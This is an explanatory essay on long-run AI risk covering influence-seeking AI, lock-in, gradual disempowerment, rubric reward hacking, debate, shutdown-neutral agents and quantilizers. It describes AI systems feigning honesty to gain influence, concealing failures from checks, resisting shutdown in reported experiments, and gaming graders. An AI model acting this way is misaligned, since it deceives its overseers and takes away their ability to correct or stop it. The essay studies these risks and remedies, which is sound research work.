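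Influence is useful for many goals, and few of them match the intended one, so influence-seekers might be the more common result. On the other hand, developers improve a system through many small changes, and it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seekers would appear, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default.

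Systems that seek influence would be hard to weed out. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. These systems would make themselves useful until so much depended on automation that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, for example if military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

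Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead agents to seek power. In a simple version of the argument, an agent can open a door that leads to one outcome or a door that leads to a choice of three. If it values the four outcomes independently and at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four, so most goals lead it to keep its options open. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to many such theorems, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and others. Even the door example is far from showing that trained agents would seek power, since training doesn't pick goals at random and having three options is very different from having power over other people.

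### Ngo's objections

Ngo raised four objections to the argument about measurable goals, the first concerning the kind of planning it requires. An AI can't easily learn which kinds of extortion go unpunished if the arrest comes months later. A police AI that hid its failures would have to stop surveys and independent studies from revealing them, while people were actively looking for them. Ngo thought that only an AI with roughly human powers of reasoning could do this. The danger would then be the familiar one of a powerful agent with the wrong goals, and would have little to do with measurement.

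Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit the argument to narrow systems. The AI he had in mind understands the world in detail, but the people building it work by trial and error because they don't understand their systems and can choose between them only by their results. Ngo then no longer fully endorsed his own critique and said he was much more sympathetic to the argument in this form.

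Ngo also doubted that competition would force anyone to hand over power. Voters rarely study the laws their politicians pass. The biggest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in cash, so they can afford to be inefficient, and governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller harms. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on competition increasing. In the example of the growing companies, nobody goes bankrupt, and the companies gain only because their goal has become easier to pursue. Ngo's point about regulation still matters, since a government could tax the companies long before they owned half of everything.

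Christiano had written that states which slow down AI will fall behind economically and militarily. Ngo answered that the United States didn't seem very worried about falling behind China. He thought that even in a new cold war, military advantage would probably come from a few pivotal technologies, which a country could develop without reshaping its whole society. He added that governments competing for economic growth would have a reason to supervise their companies more closely. Christiano thought that falling behind China was among American policymakers' main concerns.

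Finally, Ngo suggested that people might understand an automated economy better than today's, in which central planners can't see many of the most important variables. Computers would record far more, and machine learning could help to analyse it. He also expected millions of optimisers with simple goals to push in different directions and mostly cancel out. Cancelling out is likely only where their goals conflict. Two supermarkets may cancel out each other's advertising and still lobby together against a food safety law.

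Ngo remarked that someone could have written a similar warning centuries ago about machines replacing human muscle. Christiano answered that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be much more useful for some goals than for others. If automated reasoning is also about equally useful for any long-term goal, AI should help people get more of what they want, as engines did.

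### Two kinds of feedback

Whether automated reasoning favours some goals depends on what AI systems learn to aim for. Ngo and Christiano traced much of their disagreement to the distinction between feedback that is cheap enough to use in training and the more thorough feedback that people use to decide whether to release a system or keep using it. One participant in the discussion suggested that the thorough kind could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

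Neither kind is the same as what people want. Suppose a city trains a policing AI on weekly counts of reported crime and checks it with a yearly survey that asks residents whether they were victims. The AI could have learned any of these goals:

| Goal the AI learned | Weekly counts | Yearly survey | Residents' real safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer reported crimes | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Good results on whatever the city checks | Good | Good | Poor |
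| Safer residents | Good | Good | Good |

The weekly counts don't show which of the three goals an AI is pursuing. The survey would expose an AI that only discouraged people from reporting crimes, but not one that also frightened them into giving the answers it wanted.

Christiano expected that an AI that did well in training could fairly easily learn to do well on the thorough checks too. He estimated that going from one-second tasks to one-month tasks covers about six factors of ten, and going on to two years adds only about one more. But he thought that what people want is different in kind from either sort of feedback, and that nobody can define it cleanly. He compared this with an easier case, in which an AI is trained on people's ratings after a week and thoroughly checked against their ratings after a year, but what they really want is a good rating after a hundred years. Even then,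 he saw a significant chance that a system would pass the one-year check and fail later.

Ngo thought trial and error over a year would have very little influence because it allows so few attempts. If a system did well on a check it had never trained on, he thought the most likely explanation was either that its developers had designed the training well or that it was deliberately deceiving them. He also expected an AI to form its goals around people's instructions, because it responds to instructions throughout training. For much of that time, it may have no concept of reward and little ability to deceive anyone.

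Later evidence counts against Ngo's assumption that models would know little about how people grade them. The o3 checkpoints described earlier sided with their grader more as training went on. But the effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, and the tasks were too short to show what an AI would aim for over several years.

Christiano wasn't sure of the answer either. When he argued with pessimists, he put the chance that AI would learn something like friendliness, if people really tried, at 25% or 50% at least. With optimists, he was willing to put it at 50% or 75% at most.

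### How the drift could become permanent

If people could always change course, pursuing the wrong measures would be costly but not permanent. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes five mechanisms that could prevent a change of course:

- Each company or government may lose out if it gives up AI alone, even if all of them would gain by giving it up together.
- People who profit from the AI may block regulation. Clarke notes that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union to weaken climate laws.
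- People may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, especially while every figure that the AI pursues is improving.
- Society may come to depend on AI as it depends on electricity, and lose the skills to manage without it. A country with AI doctors would probably close most of its medical schools.
- The AI systems may resist, because switching them off would lower the scores they are trying to raise.

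In Clarke's account, incentives, lobbying and disagreement make people depend more and more on AI, and that dependence, together with resistance, could make the result irreversible.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only people in 1769. Early contact with the British was mostly peaceful and made the Māori richer. Tribes that sold land for guns and tools gained from the trade, while tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. But the land gave the British a base for expansion, and they later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had considerable influence over the country's future.

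The story shows how a group can lose influence through trades that each seem sensible and make it richer. It doesn't support the part of Christiano's argument about measurement, since the British didn't win because their goals were easier to measure.

An example that does involve measurement is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. Clarke reports that New York's recorded crime rate was down 80% one year, although officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually discovered the false reporting, but Clarke worries that an AI doing the same would be harder to catch because AI systems are so hard to interpret. Shah replies that AI systems are much easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing individual officers with AI needn't make things worse, though replacing a whole department with one system might.

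One critic argued that none of Clarke's mechanisms could cause a permanent catastrophe unless AI systems sought power. In the critic's view, depending on AI isn't a long-term problem if people can still notice its faults and correct them. YouTube, for example, first trained its recommendation system to maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from users' feedback. The critic saw no reason why collective decisions or honest disagreements should be much harder to resolve in a few hundred years than they are now, and saw lobbying by AI companies as a problem with the companies' values, which better-behaved AI wouldn't solve. The remaining mechanism, resistance by the AI itself, is a form of power-seeking. Another participant agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem could become permanent. Without it, poor measures would waste opportunities, as a failing school system does,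 but wouldn't end anyone's control of the future.

Power-seeking can spread among AI systems even if none of them plans to gain power. If companies keep whichever systems earn the most, and systems that gain influence by misleading people earn more, those systems will become more common. On this view, companies select influence-seekers by selecting for measurable profit, and Christiano's two kinds of failure are stages of one process.

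### Copying the winning strategy

People might keep their share of influence by copying whatever works for AI systems with the wrong goals. Christiano examined this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Money is flexible because its owner can decide later how to use it.

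The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

If the assumption holds and people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should keep about 99%. In the earlier example, everyone else would notice that the companies were growing twice as fast and would invest in the same way. They wouldn't need to value anything measurable for its own sake, since someone who cares about wisdom can pursue profit for fifty years and then spend the money on wisdom.

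People may have trouble using their wealth to get what they value. An AI that is very good at making money might be poor at using it to help people become wiser, because nobody could score its attempts. Such an AI lacks a property that some researchers call "strategy-stealing", which means being equally good at pursuing all the different things its users might want. If AI systems lack this property, people can keep all their wealth and still achieve their goals less well than an AI whose only goal is easy to measure.

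In the comments on Christiano's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai noted that many people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Suppose people hold 90% of all resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while AI systems hold the other 10% and devote all of it. People then supply only 47% of the resources devoted to the long run. Christiano had described this as a one-time advantage for AI that wouldn't keep growing, but Dai pointed out that people could still lose much of the future's potential value.

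Dai also thought that people would fail to copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an AI that defers to nobody. Christiano answered that a good assistant would follow the preferences its user would have on reflection. The user wouldn't have to choose an industry, and could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it. Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of preferences to argue that such an assistant was safe and a much broader one to argue that it could compete. Christiano denied this, but he also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

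### Holding a goal for millions of years

How much this matters for the distant future depends on whether the winners can keep their position and their goals. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to make Egypt worship a single god for ever, but the old religion returned after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would let an institution prevent such a reversal and pursue almost any goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call it lock-in when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller and stays that way. They argue mainly that this would be possible, and say much less about how likely it is.

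Past regimes fell because of foreign enemies, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellions. An institution run by AI could avoid all of these if it had no serious rivals. Its staff wouldn't age, and loyal machines could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel.

Such an institution could also store its goals almost perfectly. Suppose it keeps copies of each piece of data, each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and every year the institution restores them all to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

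Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns. The institution could guard against this by restarting an original copy of the AI to judge important decisions, or by having many copies with different experiences vote. It could also return systems to a tested state after routine work. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress so that nothing new would change its values. Finnveden and colleagues say they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

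This kind of stability is mostly a result of winning, not a reason for it. The institution would first need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. It could then take slow and wasteful precautions that would ruin a firm with competitors. Its goal wouldn't have to be measurable either, because AI systems could learn in great detail what its founders cared about and apply it to new cases. It could protect democracy or enforce a ban on terrible weapons as easily as it could maximise production. So if measurable goals have an advantage, it matters most before lock-in, while rivals are still competing over whose goals will last.

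That period may not last forever. If permanent lock-in has a 1% chance of happening each century, it has a 63% chance within 10,000 years and a more than 99.9% chance within 100,000 years.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system set out to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does these things instead, they have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more safely than one that relies on their income tax. Losing control in one area can speed up its loss in another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change laws and opinions. If this is right, Clarke's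 critic was wrong to think that a permanent loss requires AI that seeks power.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had discussed a similar process with Christiano in 2021. Critch imagined two rival cultures that both care about human values. A group that cares only about efficiency and power forms inside one culture. The group makes that culture more productive, so the other culture copies it, and eventually neither can control the people and machines devoted to production.

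Christiano asked why the power-seekers would win. People who care about human welfare can also invest for the future, and looking after everyone alive might take only a small part of their wealth. How far this sets them back depends on how they pay for it. If they set aside 1% of their wealth at the start and let that fund grow, they stay 1% behind a rival who spends nothing. If they instead spend 1% of their wealth every year while both sides earn 10% a year, after a century they have 40% as much as the rival.

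Critch answered that the productive parts of both cultures would cooperate better than the cultures themselves, because their aims are simpler and more alike. Wei Dai had similarly suggested that groups with unified values have an advantage because their members don't need to bargain over things like access to research. Christiano doubted that this applied to profit-seeking firms. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would do worse than one that sold them. Two firms that each want their own profit have similar goals but not a shared one, so coherence within each firm gives them no reason to act together against everyone else.

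The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents a much less worrying future. It distinguishes between AI methods, the applications built with them and the adoption of those applications, and forecasts that the effects on the economy and society will take decades. In this forecast, people and organisations keep most of the control, and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. Rapid progress in AI methods doesn't refute the forecast, which is about how quickly society changes. But a job controlling AI gives someone real influence only if they can overrule the AI without their employer losing business to a less careful competitor.

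History also gives some reason to doubt that people keep their influence only while others need their work. Ngo pointed out that slaves, women and colonised peoples gained better treatment despite starting with little power. He thought this was mostly because existing elites had moral concerns, backed by public opinion, and that ending the slave trade was very expensive for Britain. He expected AI to make most human skills much less valuable, as industrialisation did to the work of horses, but thought people could still press for a share of the wealth as long as they kept their political power. He was more worried that AI would do the work of keeping rulers in power, so that a small group, or even a single dictator, could rule indefinitely without anyone else's support.

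## Ways to keep influence over capable optimisers

Each part of Christiano's argument suggests a way for people to keep their influence. If measurable goals win because nobody can score the others, researchers can look for better ways to score hard work. If a persistent agent is dangerous because it stops people from switching it off, they can try to build one that won't sacrifice anything to stay on. If the damage comes from searching too hard for a high score, they can limit the search. But a design that gives up some performance also has to survive competition with designs that don't.

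### Making hard work easier to check

Poor scoring could distort AI research. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an AI that aims to do well in training will work hard only where somebody might check the result. Developers can check much capability research by running an experiment and seeing whether scores rise. Safety research is harder to check, so AI workers could speed up capability research much more. The most direct remedy is better scoring. An AI that already aims for whatever earns reward should need only a few examples to learn a new target. It might need only a description of how developers will score it, if they have been honest about scoring in the past.

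A common way to score open-ended work is with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. For a medical question, the rubric might include naming the likely cause and warning about side effects. Another AI marks the answer against each item, and the total serves as the reward in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys how rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to work that has no answer key.

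Models learn to exploit rubrics too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared training scores with a separate measure of quality that didn't use the training grader or rubrics. On medical questions, the gap between the two widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On research questions, the separate measure fell 22 points from its peak. The paper proposes scoring each question on a random selection of its criteria, so that the target keeps changing.

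*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger graders reduced cheating but couldn't make up for faults that the rubric didn't mention. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AIs argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. If one AI makes a false claim, the other can attack it, so the judge may recognise the right answer without being able to find it alone.

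Suppose an AI accountant reports that a million receipts add up to £80 million, and a rival AI disputes the figure. The judge can't add up a million receipts, but can ask the accountant for a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong too. The rival picks a wrong one, and the accountant divides that half again. After 20 rounds a single receipt is left, and the judge reads it. This works only if the rival knows where the error is and the dispute splits into parts that somebody can check. Two AIs debating whether Alice's election would improve society may never reach a claim that a judge can check as easily as a receipt.

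The experiments have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that short debates at first failed to make judges more accurate on a reading test, but that judges later did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. The paper itself, from October 2026, found that debate helps people correct their judgements but doesn't help weaker AI models do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about weak judges.

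The disagreement matters because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. If debate helps only human judges, it suits the thorough checks that Ngo had in mind, but not the large volume of feedback needed to train a system.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a training method, with a weaker AI judging a stronger one on mathematics. Debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than ordinary grading by an AI. But it needed more training steps, and accuracy levelled off below what training with an answer key achieves. The researchers think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also warn that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements.

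In the campaigner's terms, rubrics and debate are attempts to raise r, the correlation between the score and the true value. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 would double her gain from testing 10,000 strategies, from 1.16 to 2.31. Developers have a commercial reason to raise r, because customers pay for good work, but that reason is weaker for faults that customers will never notice.

### Agents that won't pay to stay on

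Thornley's plan for shutdown relies on gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent without such gaps will almost always prefer one length of operation to another. If it wants paperclips and can make more by running longer, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers more paperclips to fewer if it shuts down at noon in both cases. It has no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, however many paperclips each would bring.

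Real agents can seldom choose their shutdown time outright. Whatever they do, they might shut down at any time, and they can only change the odds. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, these agents will never pay to change the odds. In one of his examples, an AI that wants paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
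|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for allowing it. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and compares the results for each shutdown time separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it doesn't resist.

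The proof covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up, though Thornley thinks nearly all resistance does. An AI might still build a factory on top of the off switch because that was the most convenient site, so people should install several switches.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such agents. Their simplest agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same world 32 times without being able to remember its earlier runs. In run number i, its reward was

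λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins it collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. The constant λ was 0.9.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, since collecting four coins out of four earns no more than collecting two out of two. The other factor discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times. The factor then multiplies the reward for a fifth long run by 0.81 and the reward for a short run by 1.23. Because the agent can't remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

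In unfamiliar worlds, the agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11% or 18% more than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applied the method to two small language models, which chose between written descriptions of short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B had given the long options an average probability of 99.5%, and training brought this down to 48.7%. The researchers then tested something they hadn't trained directly. They offered the models a chance to make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for every shutdown time:

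| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Training on a different kind of question produced this large change, but Thornley's theory requires a probability of zero. A model with a 23% chance of paying on each of ten independent occasions would have a 93% chance of paying at least once. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even when delay gave a better score for every shutdown time.

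Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these agents give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press the button and collect 1,000 in a long one. A conventional agent always presses the button. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages about 500 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues count only the share of available coins that an agent collects in the run length it chose. They acknowledge the difference, and chose this definition because counting all coins would reward agents for preferring long runs.

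Thornley answers that agents at work will be uncertain when they will be shut down, and will behave roughly as people would if they were sure they couldn't affect their chance of dying. Such people would still save and invest, but they might also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $2 today by stealing or $1 by working, and will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Stealing makes shutdown tonight very likely. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down tonight ($2 rather than $1) and if it is still running tomorrow ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can then switch the agent off and train it to care about the law.

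Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that a script was about to shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people could treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would do harm.

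But Thornley designed his proposal as a safeguard for agents that don't care about people, and we can learn little about those agents from compliance in a mathematics test. A harder problem for his proposal is that an agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. He expects the agent to copy itself instead, since that is easy and the copies would also be neutral, but he concedes that the design doesn't guarantee this.

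*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also arrives at incomplete preferences, but in a different way. It models shutdown as one part of every action, and requires that an AI's ranking of tasks and its ranking of stopping and continuing not depend on each other.

### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general kind of restraint in 2015. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

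MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that trades shares without regard for whether it crashes the market. Suppose a human trader is equally likely to make any of a million trades, one of which would cause a crash that costs other people £1 billion. The expected harm is £1,000 per trade. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 trades with the highest expected profit. If the disastrous trade is among them, the chance of a crash is one in 10,000 and the expected harm is £100,000. A maximiser causes a crash every time if that trade looks the most profitable.

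The same reasoning gives a general bound. If p(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most p(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that can't be negative,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a),

so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful for this to hold.

The price is lower performance. If the trades' expected profits follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million, the results are:

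| Design | Average expected profit | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the trader (q = 1) | £0 | £1,000 |
| q = 0.1 | £1.75 million | £10,000 |
| q = 0.01 | £2.67 million | £100,000 |
| q = 0.001 | £3.37 million | £1 million |
| Maximiser | £4.86 million | £1 billion |

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 earns 45% less profit than the maximiser. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can do better.

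A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and quantilizing makes each of them 100 times as likely, the disaster becomes a million times as likely. A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI notes that it will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the trusted distribution, but building a powerful optimiser would be normal for an AI that imitates employees of an AI company.

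*When to use quantilization* adds that whether to use the method depends on which effects the stated goal leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the omitted effects can only be harmful. If they can also be hugely beneficial, a quantilizer may do damage by avoiding the trades that produced those benefits, and only plain imitation is safe. If the possible harm has a known limit, maximising may be better.

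Developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer. They ask a model for N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The chosen answer is one of the N, so its expected harm is at most N times that of a single answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that this method earns close to the highest reward possible for a given distance from the original model. The chosen answer may still be an odd one whose score is too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests lowering the scores of answers unlike those the model typically gives.

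### Whether restrained systems survive

If systems that pursue a goal consistently and persistently outperform others, restrained systems should fall behind. The trading firm could raise its expected profit from £2.67 million to £4.86 million per trade by replacing its quantilizer with a maximiser, while other people would bear the added risk. Firms that switched would grow faster until they crashed, and some might never crash.

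Restraint can also disappear without anyone choosing to drop it. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in an industry act to avoid replacement. Every year, companies retire 20% of the other systems but none of the ones that avoid replacement. They fill the gaps with copies of the systems still running. After 21 years, most of the systems will avoid replacement.

Pressure for coherence wouldn't be enough to undo Thornley's design. When every option leaves some chance of each shutdown time, his agents can rank all their options, so nobody can exploit gaps in their preferences. Selection for staying in operation could undo the design, and so could later training. Qwen strongly favoured long tasks before its special training, so further ordinary training might well restore that preference, and the agents might not resist the change. Redwood Research also warns that motives can shift after release, for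 example if one copy of an AI picks up an ambitious goal during a demanding task and passes it to others through shared memory.

Developers, customers and courts help decide which systems survive. Suppose audits led companies to retire 30% of the systems that avoid being replaced each year, and 20% of the others. The share of systems that avoid being replaced would fall from 1% to below 0.1% within 20 years. This decline would come entirely from what companies select for, without any change to the systems themselves.

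Legal liability can change the trading firm's choice in the same way. If the firm had to pay for the crashes it caused, and assumed the worst about which trade was disastrous, its best setting in the table would be q = 0.01. Its expected profit after damages would be £2.57 million, compared with £2.37 million at q = 0.001 and a loss of nearly £1 billion for the maximiser. Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, and not at all when a disaster would leave no courts to award damages. A firm that could pay only £50 million would do better with q = 0.001, although the expected harm to everyone else would be ten times as high.

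Some restraint also does little to hinder success. Refusing to commit murder hardly reduces anyone's chance of getting rich, and people who will do anything to win have trouble finding partners. Better scoring may even give a firm an advantage, because a firm that can recognise good work can sell it.

Auditors and courts can favour restrained systems only if they can identify them. Thornley expects neutrality about shutdown to be easier to train than good values, partly because trainers can see exactly how long an agent ran. An inspector could likewise check the value of q in a trading program. Checking that the trusted distribution deserves trust is much harder, because a market-crashing trade that it produces once in a million decisions may never have appeared in the records.
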